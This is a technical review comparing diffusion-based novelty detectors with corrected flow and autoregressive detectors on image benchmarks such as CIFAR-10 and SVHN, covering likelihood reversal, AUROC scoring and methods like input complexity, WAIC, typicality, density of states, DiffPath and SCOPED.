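# Diffusion novelty detectors compared with corrected flow and autoregressive detectors

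## What is being compared, and how is a novelty detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or novelty detection, is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. A network that classifies skin lesions will return one of its known diagnoses even for a photograph with no lesion, often with high confidence. A detector in front of the classifier can flag that photograph, so that the system abstains and a person looks at it.

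Generative models are attractive for novelty detection because they need no labels or examples of outliers. The developer fits a model to ordinary images, called the in-distribution (ID) data. For each new image, the detector computes a number called the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, where a higher value means a more suspicious image. The system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. Before applying the threshold, many detectors compute the same number for a calibration set of held-out ID images and score the new image by how unusual its number is among those. Some diffusion detectors use a base model trained on other images and use the ID data only for this calibration.

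The older detectors use flows and autoregressive models, whose raw likelihoods have a serious fault. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers devised several corrections that use image complexity, a second model, an ensemble or a test of typicality. The newer detectors use diffusion models, and many of the papers that introduce them report higher accuracy than the corrected baselines. The significance of those results depends on what each model computes and how the experimenters score the detectors.

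*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector in either group can beat chance against every possible kind of outlier, even with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution. This is because a score reduces a whole image to one number, which many different images share. Suppose the ID distribution consists of four images, each with probability 1/4, and the score is the probability. A source that produces only the first image is a different distribution, but its images get the same score as the ID images. Anyone claiming that one detector is better than another therefore needs to say which outliers it is better on.

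### What the three kinds of model compute

A flow is a network that maps an image x to a vector z of the same size, in such a way that the mapping can run backwards. Training pushes the vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of an image then follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x. The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much the mapping stretches space around x. In one dimension, if the flow is z = 2x, the point x = 1 lands on z = 2, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.054; the stretch by a factor of two doubles this to 0.108. Glow, the flow in most of these comparisons, does the same with 3,072 dimensions for a 32×32 colour image.

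An autoregressive model puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. The likelihood of the image is the product of the predicted probabilities, so log p(x) is a sum with one term per pixel. PixelCNN++ is the usual example. Like a flow, it gives an exact likelihood, but as a probability of discrete pixel values rather than a density. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) gives this exactness as the reason researchers use flows and autoregressive models for OOD detection more often than other generative models.

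A diffusion model is a network that removes noise. Training takes a clean image x, mixes it with Gaussian noise ε to make x_t = α_t x + β_t ε, and adjusts the network until its guess at the clean image has the smallest mean squared error. The two weights set the noise level t, and the network practises at all levels, from nearly clean images to nearly pure noise. To examine a new image, a detector adds noise to it, runs the network and looks at what comes out. If D is the network's guess, the score function at that noise level is (α_t D − x_t)/β_t², an identity that goes by the name of Tweedie's formula. (The score function is the gradient of the log density of noisy images; it has nothing to do with the OOD score except that some detectors compute the second from the first.)

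A single pass through a diffusion model does not return log p(x). A weighted sum of denoising errors over all noise levels gives the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and papers on diffusion detectors commonly report the negative ELBO as the NLL. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) describes reconstruction error as the natural alternative to the ELBO. The detector adds noise to an image, denoises it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The hope is that a model trained on ID images will restore them better than other images.

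The computation a detector needs is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE). *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) defines this as the number of forward passes through the network needed to score one input, and counts a Jacobian-vector product (a derivative of the network in some direction) as roughly one more pass. A flow or PixelCNN++ needs one pass for its likelihood, while the diffusion ELBO took 1,000 in the experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024). NFE is only a rough guide to running time, because networks differ in size and some passes can run in parallel while others must run in sequence.

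### The likelihood reversal

The obvious detector rejects any image to which the model assigns a low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and researchers generally expected it to work until Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it on modern models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

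They measured this in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in base 2 divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN test images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a factor of two in likelihood.

Bad luck in training does not explain the result. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, a third type of generative model. However, a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images the lower likelihood, as it should.

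### The datasets and the two kinds of shift

Nearly all comparisons between the two groups of detectors draw on the same six image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Native size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects, animals and scenes, 100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10's | 32×32 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers, 10 classes | 32×32 |
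| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 178×218 |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns, 47 categories | about 300 to 640 per side |
| TinyImageNet | Objects and animals, 200 classes | 64×64 |

A model accepts images of one size, so experimenters resize the others. For instance, *GEPC* (2026), a paper on a diffusion detector, shrinks CelebA images to 32×32.

The notation "A vs B" means that A is the ID dataset and B supplies the outliers. Raw likelihood fails on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but works on the reverse pair, SVHN vs CIFAR-10. The main benchmark of Javid and colleagues uses four datasets, each serving as ID against the other three, which gives 12 pairs. Other papers use nine pairs, in which CIFAR-100 supplies only outliers.

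These pairs differ greatly in difficulty. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near shifts, where only the meaning of the images changes, from far shifts, where their look also obviously changes. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also contain photographs of single objects, but of different kinds. SVHN and Textures are far outliers. The benchmark removes 1,207 TinyImageNet images that show CIFAR-10 classes, since these are not outliers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping. CelebA is not part of it, but pairing CelebA's faces with SVHN's house numbers or CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles makes a far shift by the same criterion.

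The grouping comes from work on classifiers, and papers on generative detectors adopted it late. Heng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that near shifts were not a standard test for generative methods. The averages in these papers therefore include few near shifts. Only two of the 12 pairs above are near shifts (CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and the reverse), and only one of the nine pairs is. A detector can have an excellent average and still be close to useless on near shifts.

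### AUROC

Nearly every paper in this field reports accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers the detector catches against the share of ID images it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher OOD score than a random ID image.

Suppose three ID images have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three outliers have scores of 3, 5 and 6. There are nine ways to pair an outlier with an ID image. The outliers at 5 and 6 score higher than all three ID images, which accounts for six pairs. The outlier at 3 scores higher than the ID images at 1 and 2 but lower than the one at 4, which adds two more. The outlier scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5.

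An AUROC of 0.09 is much worse than guessing, because the ID image gets a higher novelty score than the outlier in 91 of 100 random pairs. Heng and colleagues measured 0.091 for the NLL of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, so diffusion models can also rank images backwards, as older models do. Such a score contains a lot of information, in a sense, because negating it would give 0.909, but nobody can know to negate it without having seen the outliers. With the same NLL and ID data, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA was 0.574, which negating the score would lower to 0.426.

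### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a working system uses one, so two detectors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently at a chosen threshold.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of three ID images | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Scores of three outliers | 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 6 |
| AUROC | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
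| Outliers caught with no false alarms | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| False alarms when catching every outlier | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A is the better choice for someone who cannot tolerate false alarms, and B for someone who cannot tolerate misses, but the value 0.78 does not show this difference.

The developer has no outliers to tune on and has to set the threshold from ID data. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold just below the 50th-highest score will flag about 5% of future ID images. The type of outlier then affects only the miss rate, not the false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) fixed the false-alarm rate of ODIN, a detector that uses a classifier's confidence rather than a generative model, at 5% on CIFAR-10. ODIN missed 4.3% of TinyImageNet images, 11.4% of images from LSUN (a collection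 of scenes) and 50.9% of SVHN images. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.899, which most readers would consider good even though half of the outliers were missed. SVHN's house numbers were also harder for ODIN to detect than TinyImageNet, so "near" and "far" describe the images and do not guarantee the difficulty.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare outliers are. If 10 images in 10,000 are outliers, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms, against at most 10 correct ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of abstaining, which no benchmark can determine.

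Some papers also report a figure for one fixed threshold, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), but they differ on which class is positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts outliers as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) counts ID images as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of outliers accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted. The two figures can differ widely for the same detector. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the direction of the score is reversed when the positive class changes.

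## How do the corrected flow and autoregressive detectors work?

The five main corrections are based on different explanations of the likelihood reversal. Input complexity and the likelihood ratio assume that a likelihood mostly reflects low-level properties such as smooth areas and plain backgrounds, so they subtract an estimate of that contribution. WAIC attributes the high likelihoods to errors in individual models and checks for disagreement among several models. Typicality and density of states use the likelihoods unchanged but don't assume that a familiar image should have a high one.

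### Input complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, ranked a dozen datasets by the likelihood that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns to them. Images of a single constant colour ranked highest, followed by handwritten characters and clothing on black backgrounds, and random noise ranked lowest. To check that simplicity was responsible, they averaged the noise images over blocks of 2×2 pixels, then 4×4, and so on up to 32×32, which makes the whole image one colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, even though the images looked no more like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

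An image's size in bits after lossless compression, L(x), measures how simple the image is, because simpler images make smaller files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L(x) and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Glow's NLL is hardly more useful as an OOD score than compressed size alone, with an AUROC of 0.083 compared with 0.077. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the same bias toward simple images in rectified flows, a newer family of models related to diffusion.

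The correction is a subtraction:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Both terms in S are code lengths. A model that gives an image probability p can in principle encode it in −log₂ p bits, so S compares a specialised encoding of the image with a general-purpose one. Serrà and colleagues interpret S as a likelihood ratio in which the compressor acts as a universal model with probability 2^(−L(x)). The method assumes that the trained model outperforms the compressor by a wider margin on ID images than on any others.

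The bit counts in the next table are illustrative. The model's figures in the first two rows are close to the Glow averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the other numbers are invented.

| Model trained on | Image | Bits under the model | Bits under the compressor | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Frog | 10,600 | 13,000 | −2,400 |
| Animals and vehicles | House number | 7,300 | 7,900 | −600 |
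| House numbers | House number | 6,500 | 7,900 | −1,400 |
| House numbers | Frog | 11,000 | 13,000 | −2,000 |

With the first model, raw likelihood wrongly makes the house number look more familiar than the frog (7,300 bits against 10,600). S corrects the order because the compressor also needs fewer bits for the house number. With the second model, raw likelihood ranks the two images correctly, but the subtraction reverses their order. The frog takes 5,100 more bits than the house number under the compressor and only 4,500 more under the model, so it gets the lower OOD score.

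This can happen with real data. Osada and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.941 for input complexity when CIFAR-10 was the training data and SVHN the novel data, but 0.081 when the two were swapped. Serrà and colleagues could not have seen the problem in their original paper, since they trained their models only on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images.

Their main result is a rise from 0.083 to 0.950 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with Glow, and from 0.083 to 0.929 with PixelCNN++. They computed the ID scores on training images, which slightly inflates the detector's results. CIFAR-10's own test images should get 0.5 but got 0.618 with Glow, though only 0.514 with PixelCNN++.

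Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free because it needs no second model and no fitting, but the user still has to choose a compressor. The 0.950 result uses FLIF, a modern image format. With the same Glow, PNG gives 0.787 and JPEG2000 gives 0.974. Which compressor works better depends on the datasets. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST (handwritten digits), JPEG2000 gives 0.493, which is about chance, while FLIF gives 0.997.

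A change of compressor probably also explains most of the improvement in outlier detection that the paper attributes to larger models. The paper reports that AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 when Glow doubles from 16 to 32 flow steps per block, with PNG as the compressor for both. But elsewhere in the paper, 0.950 is the result with FLIF, and the larger model with PNG gets only 0.787.

### The likelihood ratio

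Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that were still undiscovered when the model was trained. They found that the likelihood of a DNA sequence depends heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which unrelated bacteria can share. Similarly, the log-likelihood of images under a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST had a correlation of 0.85 with their proportion of black pixels. Handwritten digits have more black around them than clothes do, so they get higher likelihoods.

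Their remedy treats an image as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, meaning the part with the objects in it, and assumes that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). Nobody can observe the split directly. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model, p₀, on damaged copies of the training images, in which each pixel has a probability μ of changing to a random value. The damage is meant to destroy shapes but leave overall statistics such as the amount of black. The OOD score is

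log p₀(x) − log p(x) = [log p₀(x_B) − log p(x_B)] + [log p₀(x_S) − log p(x_S)].

If both models describe backgrounds equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. The second bracket is strongly negative for ID images because p has learnt their shapes and p₀ has not. Input complexity has the same structure but uses an off-the-shelf compressor instead of p₀.

An autoregressive model suits this method because the subtraction can be done pixel by pixel. When Ren and colleagues plotted each pixel's terms for images of clothes and digits, the black background dominated the likelihood, while the ratio depended mostly on the shapes. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, averaged over ten training runs. They chose μ using validation outliers. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) re-implements the ratio on another PixelCNN++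 and reports slightly lower values than the original, suggesting that a simpler architecture may be the reason.

On Glow, the ratio did not improve on the raw likelihood. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a Glow and a background Glow on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.064 on SVHN with either score. The two scores' AUROCs also matched to three decimals with CelebA (0.914) and CIFAR-100 (0.520) as the outliers. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood seems to have left the order of the images practically unchanged. This would happen if log p₀ hardly varied between images, or if it varied in proportion to log p.

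Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the method's assumptions fail for models that cannot separate background from semantics as an autoregressive model can, although their example is the variational autoencoder, not Glow. Their test also differs from the original in its choice of μ. They fixed it at 0.15, in the middle of the recommended range, whereas Ren and colleagues searched for the best value and usually settled on 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The type of model is the more likely cause of so large a gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

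### WAIC

A network that has never seen a house number has had no training signal there, so its likelihood for one may depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. If so, several networks trained separately should disagree about house numbers and agree about animals and vehicles. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, built a detector on this idea. They trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and computed the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion,

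WAIC(x) = mean of log p_k(x) − variance of log p_k(x),

where k runs over the five models. A low WAIC marks an outlier, so the OOD score is its negative. In the statistical theory behind the formula, the mean and variance run over all the parameter settings that are plausible given the data. Five training runs are a rough substitute for that.

In the 2018 experiment that exposed the reversal, the log-likelihood of house numbers was higher than that of CIFAR-10 by about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To cancel that lead, the variance for house numbers has to exceed the variance for CIFAR-10 by 2,300. The five models' log-likelihoods for house numbers must then have a standard deviation of at least 48 nats, about 1% of the log-likelihood itself. Whether they differ by that much depends on how the models were trained.

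The formula also subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so the correction's relative size depends on the unit. In bits per dimension, the same spread is about 0.02 and its square about 0.0005, which is negligible against a lead of 1.08. Two programmers could follow the formula correctly and still build quite different detectors if they used different units.

Using WAIC with five Glow models, Choi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, up from 0.075 for a single Glow, and 0.997 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, up from 0.756. When they fitted ensembles of Gaussians to Gaussian data in a toy experiment, WAIC was highest at the centre and fell off in every direction, like the likelihood. Glow maps SVHN images closer to the centre than CIFAR-10 images, so they thought WAIC should have rated the SVHN images as more familiar. As far as they could tell, it succeeded because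 the distance from the centre varied more between the five models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

Other teams did not get this result. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) also trained five Glows, but every SVHN image had a WAIC within or above the range of the CIFAR-10 values. They tried matching the original optimiser and stopping rule, but neither made a difference. The table compares the published AUROCs for WAIC and the likelihood ratio.

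| Correction | Measured by | Model | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.931 |
| Likelihood ratio | Osada and colleagues | Flow | 0.542 |
| Likelihood ratio | Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.064 |
| WAIC | Choi and colleagues | Five Glows | 1.000 |
| WAIC | Osada and colleagues | Flows | 0.748 |
| WAIC | Ren and colleagues | Five PixelCNN++ models | 0.146 |
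| WAIC | Morningstar and colleagues | Five Glows | 0.143 |

The type of model could explain the spread in results for the ratio, but not for WAIC, since 1.000 and 0.143 both come from ensembles of five Glows. Some detail of the training or calculation must cause the difference, and none of these papers identifies it. The 1.000 is therefore weak evidence of how well WAIC will work on a newly trained ensemble.

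### Typicality and the Gaussian shell

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that high likelihoods for outliers are not necessarily errors, because in high dimensions a distribution can almost never produce the points where its likelihood is highest.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a small image, shows how. At distance r from the origin, its log density is

log p = −(3072/2) log 2π − r²/2,

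which is greatest at the origin. Now draw a sample. Its squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squared random numbers that average 1 each, so r² is close to 3,072 and r is close to √3072 = 55.4. The standard deviation of r is only 0.7, and almost every sample lies between 53 and 58. The samples form a thin shell, and the log density on the shell is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats below the log density at the origin.

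No sample turns up near the origin because there is so little space there. Halving the radius from 55.4 raises the log density by 1,152 nats, but it shrinks the volume of a thin shell by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or 2,129 nats. The loss of volume outweighs the gain in density by 977 nats. If the Gaussian is centred on a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, yet every sample looks like noise.

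Deep generative models show signs of the same behaviour. Researchers found that an all-black image had the highest likelihood of any input they tried on a FashionMNIST model, but the model never generates one. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate house numbers either.

The typicality test therefore flags an image whose NLL is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M images, the OOD score is

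| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the entropy of the model, meaning the average NLL of its own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues got better results by estimating H from the average NLL of the training images. To set the threshold, they draw 50 random batches of held-out ID images and take the 99th percentile of their scores. For the Gaussian above and a single image, the score works out as |r² − 3072|/2, which is zero on the shell and 1,536 at the origin. The assumption is that outliers have a different average NLL from ID images, and the test is blind to outliers for which this is false.

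With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test rejected 42% of pairs of SVHN images and 100% of batches of ten. Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation in the NLL, but all the images in a batch must come from the same source, which isn't guaranteed when a system receives one photograph at a time. The test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the NLLs of CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution as those of the faces, so no batch size would have been enough.

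Later researchers tried the typicality test on single images, and it performed fairly well on SVHN. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870 with Glow, and Serrà and colleagues measured 0.845 for an equivalent two-sided likelihood test. The main comparison table in the Serrà paper lists an AUROC of 0.420 for the typicality test on SVHN, but that number is actually the test's 42% rejection rate for pairs of images at a single threshold.

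### Why typicality tests fail

Osada and colleagues attribute the failures to image complexity. They study a version of the test that uses only the flow's vector z. ID images should land on the Gaussian shell, which has radius √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the OOD score is the distance from it, | ‖z‖ − √3072 |. In their flows, both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images landed near the shell, and the AUROC was 0.479.

They argue that two effects happen to cancel. An unfamiliar image would land outside the shell, but flows map simple images closer to the origin, where the density is higher. House numbers are unfamiliar, which would put them well outside the shell, but their simplicity brings them back to a distance ‖z‖ of about 55.4 from the origin. In support, they simplified CIFAR-10 images step by step and saw ‖z‖ shrink in all five flow architectures they tried.

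Their results for block-averaged noise are perhaps the best evidence. Raw noise lands far outside the shell, and the test detects all of it. With averaging over 2×2 blocks, the AUROC drops to 0.573, and with 4×4 blocks to 0.369. It then rises to 0.917 with 8×8 blocks and 1.000 with 32×32. One would expect this pattern if the images move inwards as they become simpler, cross the shell and end up inside it.

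Osada and colleagues conclude that no likelihood from a flow is trustworthy for OOD detection. This is too strong a conclusion about typicality tests, because ‖z‖ determines only one of the two terms in a flow's log-likelihood. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed uses the total, including the volume term, and SVHN images have a very unusual total. In their paper, a test based on ‖z‖ rejected 19% of batches of ten SVHN images, while the test based on the NLL rejected 100%.

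The cancellation does not always occur either. In the Glow models trained by Choi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images all fell inside the shell, at average radii between 42 and 54, and the ‖z‖ test scored 0.744 on SVHN.

Still, a similar coincidence can affect the total, as it does for CIFAR-10 images under a model trained on CelebA. A two-sided test also does worse than the raw likelihood when outliers have low likelihoods, as Bishop originally expected them to. In experiments by Morningstar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the two-sided typicality test scored 0.848, compared with 0.914 for the raw likelihood.

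### Density of states

Nalisnick and colleagues regarded the overlap between CelebA and CIFAR-10 as a fundamental limitation of these models' likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues replied that log p(z) and the volume term contain the information needed to tell the datasets apart, but adding them hides it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in-distribution images typically have log p(z) = −4,000 and a volume term of 1,000, for a total of −3,000. An outlier with −5,000 and 2,000 has the same total, so a typicality test on the total does not flag it, even though each term is 1,000 away from its typical value.

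Density of states (DoS) applies the idea of typicality to several statistics at once. For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues use log p(x), log p(z) and the volume term. They compute each statistic T_j for all the training images and fit a one-dimensional density q_j to the values with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every value and adds up the bumps. The OOD score of a new image is

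−Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x)).

An image is suspicious if its statistics have values that were rare in training, whether high or low. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given energy. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, but they can't be, because the first is the sum of the other two. A second version avoids this assumption by fitting all three statistics jointly with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training points.

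The method also assumes that training images and new ID images have similar statistics. Without precautions, Glow memorised its training set, which made the statistics differ. Morningstar and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large weights and checked the fit on held-out training images.

The comparison of DoS with other detectors used the same Glow models, adding only the background models that the likelihood ratio requires. It did not include the input complexity detector.

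| OOD score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.990 | 0.404 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.819 | 0.323 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.928 | 0.802 | 0.507 |
| Typicality, single images | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.970 | 0.634 |
| DoS, kernel densities | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.861 |
| DoS, SVM | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.949 |

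DoS is the only correction here that does well on all four tests. The last column supports the argument about addition, because using the terms separately raises the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.861 or 0.949. The margins over the ratio and WAIC deserve less weight because both did much better in their original papers. DoS seems fairly insensitive to the choice of statistics. In a simulation on FashionMNIST vs MNIST with a variational autoencoder, adding 10,000 statistics of pure noise lowered the AUROC by only about 1%. Statistics on which outliers look perfectly typical do more damage, since about 80 of them lowered it by the same amount.

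Keeping compressed size and log-likelihood separate also helps on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where input complexity is weak. Osada and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional density to the two quantities instead of subtracting one from the other. With PixelCNN++, this scored 0.915 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where the subtraction had scored 0.081 on a flow, and 0.953 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

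## What do the diffusion detectors measure?

Some diffusion detectors are one-sided, like raw likelihood, and others are two-sided, like the typicality test. DDPM-OOD, LMD, EigenScore and DUO flag high values, so we need a reason to expect high values on outliers. MSMA, DiffPath, SCOPED and GEPC flag values that are rare among ID images, so we only need to expect outliers to have different values.

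### Reconstruction error

DDPM-OOD, which Mark Graham and colleagues published in 2023, scores an image by its reconstruction error. As Heng and colleagues describe the method, the detector takes an image x and

1. adds Gaussian noise to it;
2. runs the model's usual sampling procedure from there, which removes the noise a little at a time until it reaches a clean image x̂;
3. measures the perceptual difference d(x, x̂) between the two images.

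With very little noise, the model returns almost any image unchanged, so outliers go undetected. When there is enough noise to erase the original, x̂ is a new ID image, which differs from x even when x is also ID. DDPM-OOD therefore uses a range of noise levels.

LMD, which Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues published in the same year, covers part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. The model fills in the gap to fit the visible part, and the detector again computes d(x, x̂). It repeats this several times because there are many ways to fill a gap. The name stands for "lift, map, detect". Covering part of an image lifts it away from the ID images, and filling the gap maps it back. A model trained on faces should do badly at completing a half-covered house number.

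A cheaper kind of reconstruction uses one pass through the network. The detector adds noise, takes the network's guess D at the clean image, and computes the squared error

e(x; t) = average over ε of ‖x − D(α_t x + β_t ε)‖².

When several clean images could have produced the noisy one, a perfectly trained D returns their average in a single pass, which may be a blur. A full sampling run produces one sharp image, but it may be the wrong one. Most of the theory below is about the single-pass error.

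### Score norms and the path to noise

Tweedie's formula gives the length of the score function as ‖α_t D − x_t‖/β_t². This is the size of the network's correction to the noisy image, in units that depend on the noise level. MSMA, the detector from *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, evaluates the score function s at L noise levels and collects the lengths in a vector,

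(‖s(x, t₁)‖, …, ‖s(x, t_L)‖).

The method fits a density to the vectors of ID images and treats a new image as suspicious if its vector has low density. Low noise levels respond to fine detail and high ones to the coarse layout, so the vector can show that an image has ordinary colours and shapes but an odd texture. Summing over the levels could hide this.

DiffPath, from Heng and colleagues, follows an image on its way to becoming noise. A diffusion model defines a deterministic path from any image to something close to Gaussian noise. After some rescaling, the path obeys

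dx̄/dγ = ε_θ(x_t, t),

where x̄ is the rescaled noisy image, γ increases with the noise level, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, which equals −β_t times the score function. So ε_θ is the rate of change along the path, and the change in ε_θ from step to step measures the path's curvature. To score an image, the detector

1. runs the network on the image, takes a step along the path towards noise, and repeats this about ten times;
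2. records ε_θ at every step, along with an estimate of its time derivative, ∂_t ε_θ, from the difference between successive steps;
3. adds up the first, second and third powers of all the components of ε_θ over all the steps, and does the same for ∂_t ε_θ, which makes six sums;
4. evaluates the density of the six sums under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the ID images, and takes the negative logarithm as the OOD score.

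The odd powers are included to preserve signs. If ε_θ has the two components (1, −2), the sums of the powers are −1, 5 and −7. Reversing both signs gives 1, 5 and 7, so only the odd powers distinguish the two cases. Heng and colleagues checked this on photographic negatives of CIFAR-10 images. A one-number version of DiffPath, which uses only the squares of ∂_t ε_θ, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the six sums separated negatives from originals almost perfectly.

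The negatives also expose a gap in the theory behind the method. Heng and colleagues start from a theorem that expresses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, as a weighted sum over noise levels of the squared difference between their score functions. But two score functions can differ everywhere and still have the same length. In the paper's example, two Gaussians of equal width are centred at a and b, and the path statistics are proportional to ‖a‖ and ‖b‖. Heng and colleagues conclude that the statistics should differ more as the Gaussians move apart. This isn't true if b = −a, because the two lengths are then equal however far apart the Gaussians are. The six sums can distinguish the Gaussians in that case, but no theorem establishes which other differences they can detect.

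The theorem also assumes the correct score function for each distribution, but DiffPath uses one base model, trained on either faces or ImageNet's varied photographs, for every dataset. Heng and colleagues justify this empirically, having observed that the face model mapped CIFAR-10 and SVHN images to approximately Gaussian noise, though traces of the original images sometimes remained. Some training is necessary, since a network with random weights averaged an AUROC of 0.501, about chance.

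DiffPath's curvature estimate captures more than Heng and colleagues say it does. The exact curvature has three terms, two of which need derivatives of the network with respect to the image, and they say that they keep only the derivative with respect to time. But their estimate uses the difference in ε_θ between consecutive points on the path, and both the image and the time change between those points. The difference therefore approximates the sum of all three terms, up to a scale factor.

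### Score norm over curvature

SCOPED combines the length of the score function with the curvature of the log density itself, at a single point. With s(x) = −∇ log p(x), and κ(x) for the sum of the second derivatives of −log p in every pixel direction, Barkley and colleagues define

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x).

For samples from p, the average of the numerator equals the average of the denominator, by a standard identity. An isotropic Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d dimensions shows what the ratio does. Here s(x) = x/σ² and κ(x) = d/σ², so

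T(x) = ‖x‖² / (dσ²).

T is 1 on the Gaussian shell, 0.25 halfway to the centre, and 0 at the centre. With d = 3,072, the standard deviation of T over samples is only 0.026. The log density of this Gaussian is a constant minus 3,072 T/2, so checking whether T is close to 1 is equivalent to the typicality test.

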